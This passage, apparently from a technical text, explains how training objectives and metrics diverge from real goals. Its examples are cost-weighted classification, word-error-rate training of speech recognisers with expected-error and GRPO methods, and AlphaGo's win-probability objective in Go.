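Designers still need to ask people which mistakes are worse, because confusing less similar classes isn't always more harmful. Zhang, Kou and colleagues (2023), in *A Crowd-AI Collaborative Duo Relational Graph Learning Framework*, point out that a person is more like a giraffe than a desk, but people are more offended when software labels them as an animal than as furniture. The researchers showed misclassified photos to paid online workers, who rated the social harm of each mistake, named the social issue they had in mind and judged how easy the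 two classes were to confuse. A program then predicted ratings for pairs of classes the workers hadn't seen, and the classifier used both kinds of rating. On two large sets of photos, this reduced the harm from mistakes and raised accuracy, so the two goals don't always conflict.

Chan and colleagues surveyed the public about how bad it would be for a self-driving car to mistake one kind of object in a street scene for another. Between 2019 and 2020, 520 people answered a total of 5,045 questions, using a scale from 1, as bad as confusing a car with a bus, to 1 million, which meant fatal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer as a passenger in the car or as someone else on the road. For mistaking a person for drivable road, the passengers' average rating was about 55,000 and the other group's was about 320,000. Women also rated this mistake as much worse than men did.

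The researchers then applied the costs to a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street picture. They didn't retrain the network.

| Costs used | Share of person pixels found | Share of "person" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| Average of all participants | 94.3% | 85.5% |
| Participants answering as passengers | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Participants answering as others on the road | 93.7% | 86.2% |

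With each of the survey's matrices, the network found more of the people but also detected people where there were none, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. A standard score across all classes fell from 90.0% to 81.6%.

The last two rows are probably the reverse of what the participants intended. Participants who answered as other road users gave a higher cost to overlooking a person, yet the network found slightly fewer people when it used their costs. They also gave higher costs to seeing a person who isn't there, and only the ratios between costs affect the decision. Rating one mistake at a time doesn't show people this trade-off. A survey could show it by asking them to compare the two mistakes directly, as in Russell's questions. Chan and colleagues don't recommend their matrices for use in real cars.

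### Training with the costs or applying them afterwards

Besides using the costs to choose an answer, designers often build them into training by making mistakes on an important class count more in the loss. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) recommends this kind of reweighting, and *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that training with the same costs as a metric should improve performance on that metric.

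The economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this assumption and found that it failed. They compared two procedures:

- Weighted training multiplies the loss on each example by the weight of its true class. The important class had 99 times the weight of any other.
- Ex post weighting trains the model with the ordinary loss and adjusts its probabilities afterwards.

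The adjustment multiplies each class's probability by its weight, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. If q_y is the model's probability for class y and w_y is the weight, the adjusted figure is

w_y q_y / Σ w_z q_z, with the sum taken over all classes z.

For example, a 5% probability of pneumonia becomes 99 × 0.05 / (99 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 84%. The program then picks the class with the highest adjusted figure. With two classes, this is the same as raising an alarm whenever the original probability is above 1%, which is the threshold when a missed case is treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

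The researchers used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with none, and two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They repeated each training run five times. In six of the seven tests, they gave extra weight to a single class, and in the seventh they weighted every class by its rarity.

They scored both procedures on weighted loss and classification utility. Weighted loss, the function that weighted training is meant to minimise, is calculated from the probabilities, and lower is better. Classification utility depends only on the final answers, with each correct answer given the weight of its class, and higher is better. The table shows averages over five runs, with weighted training first in each pair.

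| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss: trained with weights / adjusted afterwards | Classification utility: trained with weights / adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 / 0.749 | 0.292 / 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 / 0.383 | 0.333 / 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 / 0.211 | 0.597 / 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 / 0.347 | 0.355 / 0.363 |
| X-rays, weighted by rarity | 0.723 / 0.696 | 0.125 / 0.130 |
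| Cat, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 / 0.024 | 0.988 / 0.989 |
| Maple tree, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 / 0.159 | 0.960 / 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had a lower weighted loss than weighted training in all seven tests, even though weighted training was minimising that loss. In every test except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best run of weighted training. Designers still have to account for costs, because the ordinary model did worse than weighted training in the pneumonia test when the researchers left its probabilities unadjusted.

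### Why weighted training did worse

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that a loss function does in training. It affects which answer the model gives when it is unsure and how much the model gains from telling pictures apart. They argue that the weights are right for the first purpose but can weaken the second.

With a weight of 99, the best output is 92% for an X-ray with a 10% probability of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% probability. These outputs are almost the same, so the model gains little by learning to tell the two X-rays apart. Suppose that 30% of a group of X-rays show pneumonia, and the model learns to divide them into two equal groups with rates of 10% and 50%. By the researchers' formulas for two classes, this reduces the ordinary loss by 17% but the weighted loss by only 11%. Because training works by reducing the loss, the weighted version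 pushes the model less strongly to learn the distinction.

At very low probabilities, weighting instead strengthens the incentive to learn. If the model divides a group with a rate of 1% into halves with rates of 0.2% and 1.8%, the ordinary loss falls by 7% and the weighted loss by 15%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this effect at extreme probabilities. Only 0.3% of the X-rays in their training data showed pneumonia. Many of the X-rays therefore probably fall in the very low range, and weakened incentives may not fully explain the pneumonia result.

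Weighting may also make training noisier, because a few heavily weighted pictures have so much influence. The researchers note that their results fit a related finding in statistics, that unweighted estimates are more reliable under certain conditions. They doubt that this explains the results, because the ordinary model should then have won even without the adjustment, and it didn't. But unadjusted probabilities ignore the costs, so they would score badly on a weighted loss however well the model had learned, and noise could still be part of the cause.

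### Limits of the result

The final answers improved much less than the weighted loss did. Classification utility rose by 5.8% for pneumonia, was unchanged to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration, and rose by less than 1% for the two CIFAR classes. A hospital that shows doctors the probabilities has more to gain than one that uses only the answers, which might notice little difference.

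The tests also covered only a few situations. The models chose among many classes, and the researchers' earlier work on pneumonia as a yes-or-no question had found only small effects. Except in the test that weighted classes by rarity, the researchers used only one ratio, 99 to 1. For the CIFAR tests, they chose the hardest class in each set because the models were already almost perfect on the others. They also reported each run at the point in training where it did best on the test pictures, which probably makes both procedures look better than they are but shouldn't favour either.

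Other work suggests that the effect of weighting depends on the data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses mathematically what happens when designers retrain only a network's last layer, and measures the result by the error rate of the worse-performing class. Weighting helps when the classes are only mildly separated and hurts when they are far apart. The paper compares weighted training with an ordinary model with unadjusted outputs, so it doesn't show that weighted training would beat weighting the outputs after training.

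Earlier researchers had mostly expected it to matter little whether the costs were applied during training or in the final decision. According to Autor and colleagues, the computer scientist Charles Elkan, who derived the threshold formula for two classes in 2001, conjectured that adding costs to training might not change performance much. In a 2022 comparison, Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded that using the costs at either stage matters more than which stage is chosen. Even when both procedures perform equally well, applying the costs after training has a practical advantage, because a hospital that revises its costs can change one formula instead of training a new model.

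## Training a system on its metric

A small change to a model's parameters usually leaves its accuracy or word error rate unchanged, so ordinary training can't improve either number directly. Training uses a gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed by a tiny amount. Suppose a classifier sees a photo of a cat and gives "dog" a probability of 62% and "cat" 38%. A tiny change to one parameter might move these to 61% and 39%. Accuracy jumps only when "cat" passes 50%, so here it stays the same and its gradient is zero.

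### Cross-entropy

Designers instead minimise a smoother function called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. For one picture, cross-entropy equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the stored label. If that label is "cat", raising its probability from 38% to 39% lowers the cross-entropy from 0.97 to 0.94, so the gradient now reflects the improvement.

Cross-entropy can improve while accuracy falls. Suppose a classifier has to choose between two labels for each of two pictures, and a round of training changes its probabilities like this:

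| | Correct label, picture 1 | Correct label, picture 2 | Accuracy | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 5% | 50% | 1.75 |
| After | 45% | 45% | 0% | 0.80 |

Training can reduce a classifier's cross-entropy loss while making it less accurate. Suppose the probability it gives the correct label falls from 60% to 45% on one picture and rises from 5% to 45% on another, so that it was right about the first picture and is now wrong about both. The total loss still falls, because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The change on the second picture lowers the loss by 2.20, while the change on the first raises it by only 0.29.

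This conflict arises because the model is still far from perfect. If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way show dogs, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "dog" a probability of 70%, and picking the more probable label then also gives the highest possible accuracy. A model with the lowest possible cross-entropy would therefore also have the highest possible accuracy. Real models fall short of this, but the two measures usually improve together, and the probabilities are useful to anyone who later wants to treat some errors as worse than others.

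For a recogniser that writes its transcript one token at a time, cross-entropy is the sum of −ln p over the tokens of the reference transcript. Google's *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) describes this loss as not closely related to WER. One reason is that the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text in training, but from its own earlier output, including any mistakes, in use.

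Another reason is that the loss sums over tokens regardless of what they represent. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser that also records who spoke and when. In its training data, the times accounted for half of the cross-entropy and the speaker numbers for only 2%. The team multiplied the loss on speaker numbers by 10, which substantially improved cpWER, a version of WER that also penalises words attributed to the wrong speaker.

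### Expected word errors

A recogniser gives a probability to every possible transcript of a recording, and those probabilities change smoothly even when the output doesn't. This makes it possible to train on word errors after all. Let P(y) be the probability of transcript y and W(y) the number of word errors in it. The expected number of errors is

E = Σ P(y) W(y), added up over all possible transcripts y.

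The gradient of E, written ∇E, follows in three steps:

1. The number of errors in a given transcript doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Only the probabilities do, so ∇E = Σ W(y) ∇P(y).
2. By the rule for differentiating logarithms, ∇P(y) = P(y) ∇ln P(y). This gives ∇E = Σ P(y) W(y) ∇ln P(y), which is an average over the model's own transcripts. A program can estimate it by drawing a few of them at random.
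3. The probabilities always add up to 1, so Σ P(y) ∇ln P(y) = 0. Subtracting the same number from every W(y) therefore leaves the gradient unchanged. Subtracting E gives

∇E = Σ P(y) [W(y) − E] ∇ln P(y).

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which makes transcripts with more errors than average less probable and those with fewer errors more probable. The subtraction matters in practice because the program draws only a few samples. If it draws two transcripts with 11 and 12 errors, the second formula lowers the probability of both, while the third raises the probability of the one with 11 errors and lowers that of the other.

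In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, this formula is called the policy gradient. REINFORCE is the classic method of estimating it from samples. Here the action is to output a transcript, and the reward is higher when the transcript has fewer errors. The formula does not use a gradient of W, so the same method works for any score that a program can compute for a finished transcript.

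### A list of three transcripts

Suppose a recogniser considers only three transcripts, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They contain 2, 1 and 0 errors. The expected number of errors is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.3.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model has one adjustable score s for each transcript and computes each probability as eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all three transcripts. The gradient for each score is then P × (W − E), and each training step subtracts that gradient from the score. The last two columns show the probabilities after one and two steps.

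| Transcript | Errors | W − E | P × (W − E) | P at first | P after one step | P after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +0.7 | +0.35 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| B | 1 | −0.3 | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| C | 0 | −1.3 | −0.26 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Training lowers A and raises the other two. The expected number of errors falls from 1.3 to 1.10 and then to 0.89. If the recogniser outputs its most probable transcript, however, the actual number of errors stays at 2 after the first step and drops to 0 after the second, because it can change only when the output changes.

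Cross-entropy training raises the probability of only the correct transcript, C, and lowers the probabilities of A and B, although B is better than A. Expected-error training at first raises B's probability too, because B is better than average. Once the expected error falls below 1, B is worse than average and training lowers its probability.

### Early results

A real recogniser has far too many possible transcripts to calculate the expected word error rate by summing over all of them. *Optimizing expected word error rate via sampling for speech recognition* (Shannon, 2017) describes earlier attempts to calculate it exactly over a network of likely transcripts, which one group found impractical beyond about 10 to 20 words. The standard method instead minimised the expected number of short slices of sound for which the recogniser chose the wrong speech unit, which is easier to compute because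 the mistakes add up along the recording.

Shannon estimated the gradient from 100 sampled transcripts per recording. On requests to Google Home, a smart speaker, WER fell from 6.6% with the standard method to 6.2%. On four voice search tests it fell by a relative 3% to 6%, for example from 14.0% to 13.2% with added noise. The standard method already went beyond cross-entropy, so these gains come from counting words instead of slices of sound. The voice search comparison may slightly favor the new method, because Shannon used the same step size for both and notes that a smaller one might have suited the standard method better.

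In *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017) took recognisers trained with cross-entropy alone and trained them further to minimise the expected number of word errors. When they estimated the gradient from random samples, this expected number fell by about half on held-out recordings, but the WER of the transcripts that the system actually output got worse. They suspect this happened because the system searches for a highly probable transcript when in use, whereas random sampling also draws improbable ones. Training can then reduce the expected number of errors by improving transcripts that the system would never output.

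Replacing the random samples with the four most probable transcripts, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, worked better. On voice search, WER fell from 8.1% to 7.5% for one model and from 7.2% to 6.9% for another. This method still trains on a stand-in for WER, though a much closer one, because it needs cross-entropy to keep training stable, both to train the models first and as a small part of the new loss.

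### Reinforcement learning with an error-rate reward

Many current recognisers use a large language model to write the transcript, and their developers have borrowed a training method from language models called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each recording:

1. The recogniser produces a group of transcripts, often between 4 and 16.
2. A program gives each one a reward, usually 1 − WER.
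3. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of transcripts with a positive result and lowers the others, with limits on how far the model can move.

The *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) notes that this method is similar to the older expected-error training when WER is the reward. The main difference is the division in step 3, which gives a group whose transcripts differ by one error about as much influence as a group whose transcripts differ by ten.

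*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to two of Amazon's recognisers after ordinary training. The larger recogniser's WER fell from 25.5% to 21.4% on a varied collection of English speech and from 9.7% to 9.0% on European Parliament speeches, but rose from 4.87% to 4.95% on audiobooks.

The gains were much larger on recorded meetings, which neither stage of training had included. The smaller recogniser's WER fell from 56.0% to 20.0%. Most of the improvement came from a drop in invented words, from 38.4 to 2.8 per 100 reference words, while missed words rose slightly. Cross-entropy had trained the recogniser to continue the correct text but had hardly trained it to stop when the audio no longer supported more words.

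Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, found a similar effect when adapting a recogniser to bank customers' phone calls. Privacy rules make such calls hard to collect, so the researchers also tried training on computer-generated speech made from the same transcripts. They tested every version on real calls:

| Training on bank calls | WER with synthetic speech | WER with real speech |
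|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 36.7% | 10.3% |
| WER reward | 22.1% | 10.8% |
| Cross-entropy, then WER reward | 20.2% | 9.5% |

The WER reward helped only slightly with real speech, and only as a second stage. It helped greatly with synthetic speech, again mainly by reducing invented words. Kumar and colleagues argue that cross-entropy forces the model to reproduce every token of the reference, even where the synthetic voice has garbled the sound, so the model learns to write fluent text that the audio doesn't support. A reward for the whole transcript makes one garbled moment matter less.

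### When the error rate is a poor reward

Training on WER doesn't always give the lowest WER. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, trained an Alibaba recogniser with a WER reward on randomly chosen recordings. WER hardly changed on short recordings, from 10.25% to 10.17%, and rose on long ones, from 6.35% to 6.63%. They then added recordings on which recognisers had disagreed, penalties for invented text and a reward for correct keywords. WER fell to 9.71% on short recordings and 6.03% on long ones. Because they changed the rewards and the recordings together, this result doesn't show how much each contributed. An intermediate version suggests that the choice of recordings mattered a lot, because harder recordings lowered WER on long audio even without the keyword reward.

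Part of the explanation is that the method learns only from differences within a group. If every transcript of a recording has the same number of errors, each one equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from the recording. This happens with very easy speech. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) describes a recogniser with a WER of 1.09% on its training recordings. Picking the best of several candidate transcripts for each recording would have lowered that only to 1.08%. Further training on WER made the model drift away from its best state. The paper suggests reward hacking as a possible cause but accepts that random noise could also explain the drift. Noise seems the simpler explanation, since there was almost nothing left to learn.

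Very hard speech causes a similar problem. In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser for badly degraded recordings, such as distant voices in echoing rooms. Below a WER of about 30%, most errors were single wrong words. Above that, the recogniser tended to drop or invent whole stretches, and WER barely distinguished transcripts that kept the outline of a sentence from those that lost it. After training with the WER reward alone, WER on one test was 7.73% or 7.62%, depending on the algorithm, up from 7.59%.

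The next objective combined WER with two other scores. One gives partial credit for a wrong word that is spelled like the right one. The other measures how much of the reference survives in the right order and whether the length is about right, and it counts more when a transcript's WER is 30% or higher. Training on this mixture reduced WER to 7.35%. Missing content, as rated by a language model, fell by about half, a much bigger change than the fall in WER. But the mixture needed careful tuning, because raising the weight of the new scores from 0.6 to 0.8 increased WER on one set of noisy recordings from 7.4% to 9.1%.

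Kumar and colleagues' comparison of rewards gives mixed support to the advice to train on the metric itself. The WER reward gave the lowest WER, 16.77%, but a reward based on character errors and length came within 0.04 percentage points of it. A reward based on character errors alone gave a higher character error rate than the WER reward, 11.97% against 11.63%. A reward has to guide learning as well as measure the result, and the metric used for the final evaluation isn't always the best one for training.

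The way a recogniser chooses its output also matters, as it did for Prabhavalkar and colleagues. Deployed recognisers normally pick their most probable words instead of sampling at random, so *NIM4-ASR* (2026) describes gradually reducing the randomness of the sampled transcripts during training to make them more like the system's output in use.

### Rewards based on meaning

Because the policy gradient works with any score, developers can also reward a transcript for its meaning. Xie and colleagues tried replacing their two extra rule-based scores with a rating from a language model. The WERs on three tests were within about 0.1 points of those from the rules, but each training step took 62 seconds instead of 20, so they kept the rules.

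Other systems use meaning as the reward when there is no reference transcript. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) adapts Whisper separately to each recording. It samples several transcripts, scores how well each one's meaning fits the audio, and applies REINFORCE after subtracting the average score from each. *Customizing Speech Recognition Model with Large Language Model Feedback* (2025) takes its rewards from a language model and compares GRPO with simpler methods, such as training only on the best-rated transcript. In both cases, the recogniser can also learn the scoring model's mistakes.

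In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a lower WER when they optimised for similarity of meaning than when they optimised for WER. They left the recogniser's parameters unchanged and had a language model correct its transcripts by following a short file of written instructions. A program proposed changes to the file and kept only those that improved the chosen score, either similarity of meaning or WER, on held-out recordings.

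### Choosing the transcript with the lowest expected errors

A developer can also use the metric after training, when the recogniser picks its output. Most systems look for the most probable transcript. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead picks the transcript with the lowest expected number of word errors, based on the probabilities the recogniser assigns to what the speaker may have said.

The two choices can differ when several similar transcripts share most of the probability. Suppose a recogniser considers these three:

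| Transcript | Probability | Expected errors if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| book a table for two | 40% | 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.40 |
| look at table four too | 35% | 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.85 |
| look at table four | 25% | 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.95 |

Of the three transcripts, the first is the most probable, but if it is wrong, it has four wrong words. The other two differ from each other by one word, so choosing one when the other is correct produces only one error. The second transcript has the lowest expected number of errors.

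The most probable transcript has the best chance of being entirely correct, so it is better for a command that fails if any word is wrong. The transcript with the lowest expected number of errors is better for someone who will correct the text by hand, because it leaves fewer words to fix on average.

*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025) tested the method on Whisper without further training. The program sampled up to 64 transcripts of each recording and chose the one most similar to the rest. On clear audiobook recordings, the largest model's WER fell from 3.6% to 2.9%, or to 3.1% with only four samples. In loud background noise it fell from 8.1% to 5.7%.

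Jinnai measured similarity with BLEU instead of WER, because choosing by a metric tends to inflate that metric without an equal gain in quality. But in recorded meetings, where many utterances are as short as "yeah", BLEU often gave every candidate the same score, and WER rose from 38.0% to 56.8%. The method also can't correct a fault that most of the samples share, such as a tendency to leave words out, and it takes too much computation for many live uses.

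### The gap that remains

Direct training brings the training objective closer to the metric without fixing any mismatch between the metric and the goal. In the earlier example, a doctor dictates "the patient has no history of asthma". With 1 − WER as the reward, the transcript that drops "no" scores 0.86, and the harmless one with two small errors scores 0.71. If a group contains only these two, training makes the dangerous transcript more probable and the harmless one less probable. Cross-entropy training would at least push the system towards the correct sentence.

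Direct training can still help the doctor. When it removes dozens of invented words from every hundred, as it did on Amazon's meetings, the transcript improves for almost any purpose. The risk is greater when the remaining errors are few and differ in importance, because training may then reduce the total number of errors while adding errors in the words that matter.

Normalisation can also widen the gap. Shannon's training ignored capitalisation and punctuation when counting errors. A reward that ignores punctuation does not train a recogniser to punctuate correctly, even if readers of its transcripts rely on punctuation.

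Developers of commercial recognisers seem to accept that WER alone is too narrow a target. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* uses 1 − WER as the main reward but adds rewards for keywords, terms the user has listed and names from earlier in the conversation, and a penalty for invented text. Like error rates that count only medical terms, these additions would miss the dropped "no" unless a person or the language model that picks keywords had marked "no" as a keyword.

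When a speech recogniser's output goes to another program, developers can train the recogniser to improve that program's results, as He and colleagues recommend for translation. This objective is closer to what a user of a translation system wants, but it still rewards matching the wording of particular human translations.

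## Win probability as the objective of a Go program

Players of a Go match are trying to win, whereas a low word error rate is only a proxy for a useful transcript. A program trained on wins and losses therefore has mostly the right objective for matches between equals. Problems arise when people want something other than a win, and when the program's estimate of its chances is wrong.

### Territory, komi and handicap stones

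In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Black moves first. Stones stay in place unless the opponent surrounds and captures them. Under the rules most programs use, each player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround at the end of the game.

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives bonus points called komi, typically 7.5. The half point rules out ties. Suppose Black ends with 184 of the 361 intersections and White with 177. With komi, White has 184.5 points and wins by half a point.

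The weaker player can take Black and start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. White then begins well behind. Players can also even out a game by changing komi.

### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

AlphaGo combines several neural networks with a search through possible continuations. One network learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and another is a copy of it that continued training on wins (+1) and losses (−1). Silver and colleagues had this copy play each game against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, so that it wouldn't adapt to a single opponent. The policy gradient then made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. A good move in a lost game also became less probable, but good moves occur more often in wins, so over many games they became more probable on average. This training took one day and 1.28 million games.

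Another network, the value network, predicts the average result if the win-trained network played both sides from a given position. Its output, v, runs from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The win probability is (v + 1)/2, so a value of 0.6 means an 80% chance of winning. A win by half a point and a win by 50 points both count as +1 in training, so the value network is not trained to predict the margin.

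To choose a move, AlphaGo repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the moves with the highest Q + u until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. Q is a move's average result so far, and u is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has seldom tried.
2. The move predictor gives each legal move in the new position a probability, P.
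3. The program evaluates the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast game played to the end.
4. It adds this evaluation to the average of every move that led there.

It then plays the move it has searched most often.

A cruder move predictor plays the fast games. It matches only 24.2% of expert moves, but it takes 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the main predictor. The version that averaged the two evaluations won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one. The complete program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

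### Predicting moves, winning games and guiding the search

The move predictor matched up to 57.0% of expert moves. It lost more than 80% of its games against the network trained to win, but it worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues attributed that advantage to its more varied suggestions.

Variety could matter because of the bonus u, which is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the network gives a move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose one network gives the two best-looking moves probabilities of 40% and 35%, and another gives them 95% and 3%. If the moves have equal averages so far, the search with the 40/35 network tries the second move after one visit to the first, while the search with the 95/3 network tries it only after 31 visits. If the second move is actually better, the search takes longer to discover this with the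 more confident network.

Without a search, that confidence does little harm if the favourite move is usually good. Inside a search, the network suggests moves worth checking, and its head-to-head win rate doesn't measure how well it does that. Silver and colleagues didn't test their explanation separately. Training on wins was still useful for judging positions, since a value network that learned from the win-trained network's games worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the move predictor's games.

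Prediction accuracy could also be misleading. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo's medium-sized move predictor with others of different sizes. They also tried averaging a predictor's outputs over several rotations and reflections of the board, which improves accuracy but takes longer.

| Move predictor | Expert moves matched | Time per position | Wins without search | Wins inside AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
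| Small | 54.6% | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| Medium (used in AlphaGo) | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| Large | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| Large, 2 orientations | 56.5% | 13.9 ms | 67% | 38% |
| Large, 4 orientations | 56.9% | 27.6 ms | 69% | 14% |
| Large, 8 orientations | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

Without search, the more accurate predictors generally won more games. Inside AlphaGo, the most accurate one won only 5% of its games, because it was so slow that the search could examine far fewer positions. Using this predictor, whose accuracy was 57.0%, would have made the program much weaker. Comparing complete programs with the same thinking time is a better way to choose a predictor.

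### Points given away by a program that is ahead

Suppose one move has a 99.8% chance of leading to a 20-point win and another has a 99.9% chance of leading to a 2-point win. A program that maximises win probability plays the second. If both moves are certain to win, the objective ranks them equally, and the program's choice may depend on tiny errors in its estimates.

*SAI*, by Morandin, Amato and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo and similar programs play weaker moves when ahead and often win by small margins. A small margin alone doesn't prove that the winner played weaker moves, because the game may have been close. A later experiment with Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor, provides better evidence. In a second *SAI* paper, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) had Leela Zero play 200 games on a 9×9 board against a weaker program, and it won them all. Two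 strong amateurs reviewed 20 of these games without knowing which program had won, and found that the winner had played needlessly weak moves in nine of them.

However, a program that plays only to win doesn't always waste points. In the earlier work, the researchers set up a position on a 7×7 board that White would win with any move, even a pass, but one move won by the largest margin. Networks playing only to win still chose that move more than 90% of the time, probably because they had learned that moves of that type are usually good.

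### Handicap games

Handicap games cause the opposite problem. A program that gives its opponent several stones may start with a win probability close to zero whatever it plays. If its estimates for two moves are 1.2% and 1.3%, the difference may be noise. The estimates are also too pessimistic, because they come from games between equally strong players. A handicap opponent is weaker and will probably make mistakes, so a sensible plan is to keep the game close and wait for those mistakes.

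Morandin and colleagues say that Go programs that maximize win probability play badly in handicap games. They also point out that programs trained only with a komi of 7.5 can't properly be used with a komi of 6.5, which is common in professional games.

In tests by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo still won most of its games against much weaker programs that received four handicap stones: 77% against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. White normally gives up komi in a handicap game, but AlphaGo kept its 7.5 points because its value network was trained only with that komi, so the four stones were worth three free moves instead of the usual three and a half. The results show that AlphaGo was far stronger than its opponents, but not that it played handicap games as well as it could have.

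### Hopeless moves in game four

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of its fourth game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. Hassabis reports that Lee then played a brilliant move, number 78, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

In between, AlphaGo played several moves that made no sense to observers. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf (2016) singles out moves 87 and 161, both threats that Lee could easily answer. Such threats lose points or use up future opportunities. Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, thinks the search produced these moves because it averages over the opponent's replies, including bad ones.

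A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a quiet move gives a 12% chance of winning. A threat gives 10% if the opponent answers correctly and 60% if the opponent plays elsewhere. If the search follows the correct answer 90% of the time, its average for the threat is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%.

The threat then looks better than the quiet move. But a professional will always answer the threat correctly, so its real value is 10%. Kierulf suggests using the opponent's best reply here instead of an average. He worked from the published design and had no access to AlphaGo's calculations, so his explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

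Go players usually resign when they have clearly lost, and many find it discourteous when an opponent keeps making empty threats. Kierulf calls AlphaGo's behaviour petulant. A program that maximises win probability has no reason to resign, because resigning turns even a tiny chance of winning into a certain loss. DeepMind therefore added a separate rule. In the version Silver and colleagues describe, AlphaGo resigns when its estimated chance of winning falls below 10%. Such a rule can't prevent pointless moves if those moves keep the estimate above the threshold.

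### Whether these are faults

AlphaGo's objective was to maximize its probability of winning, not its territory, so giving away spare points was not a fault. The Future of Life Institute notes that people expected a strong program to build a visible lead in territory, and professionals mistook some of AlphaGo's moves for errors.

A larger lead may still be the better choice even when winning is the only goal, because estimates of win probability can be wrong. Irpan (2016) suggests that people seek larger leads because they know their predictions are imprecise. A player who expects to win by one point but could be off by two has good reason to want more. Irpan thinks that programs don't need this margin because they can calculate their uncertainty exactly and trust the result. But AlphaGo misjudged an important position in game four, which counts against that view. Suppose a program estimates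 a 99% chance of success for a plan to win by half a point and 98% for a plan to win by ten. If it has overvalued one corner by two points, only the second plan wins.

AlphaGo's empty threats in game four probably lowered its real chance of winning, so they were mistakes even by its own objective. Changing the objective wouldn't necessarily have prevented them, because the search would still have averaged over bad replies by the opponent.

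Giving away points is a fault in a program used for teaching and analysis. A student learning to finish a game needs to know that one move is worth three points more than another, and can't learn this from a program that reports a 99.9% win probability for both. Morandin and colleagues suggest that a program that accounts for margins could teach good endgame play, give students a handicap that shrinks as they improve, and rank players by the number of points they need to win half their games.

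### Why raw margin is a poor reward

Training a program to maximise its average margin would make every point count, but it would also encourage bad gambles. Suppose a program has to choose between these moves:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| If it wins | by 0.5 points, 99% of the time | by 20 points, 60% of the time |
| If it loses | by 0.5 points, 1% of the time | by 5 points, 40% of the time |
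| Expected margin | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.49 | 0.60 × 20 − 0.40 × 5 = 10 |

The expected margin favours B by a wide gap, although B loses 40 times as often. Someone playing a match should choose A.

Maximising the margin can also make a losing program too cautious. Suppose a safe move loses by 5 points for certain, while a risky one has a 20% chance of winning by 1 point and an 80% chance of losing by 30. The expected margins are −5 and −23.8, so the program plays the safe move and loses. A program that maximises win probability plays the risky move, which is right in a match, even if the final score is worse.

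Morandin and colleagues expect programs rewarded for their margin of victory to play worse, because AlphaGo-style searches average their evaluations over many positions, and a few enormous wins could outweigh many narrow ones. They also cite earlier research that found the margin less robust as a reward than a simple win or loss, and note that the strongest programs had long used win or loss.

### Changing komi inside the program

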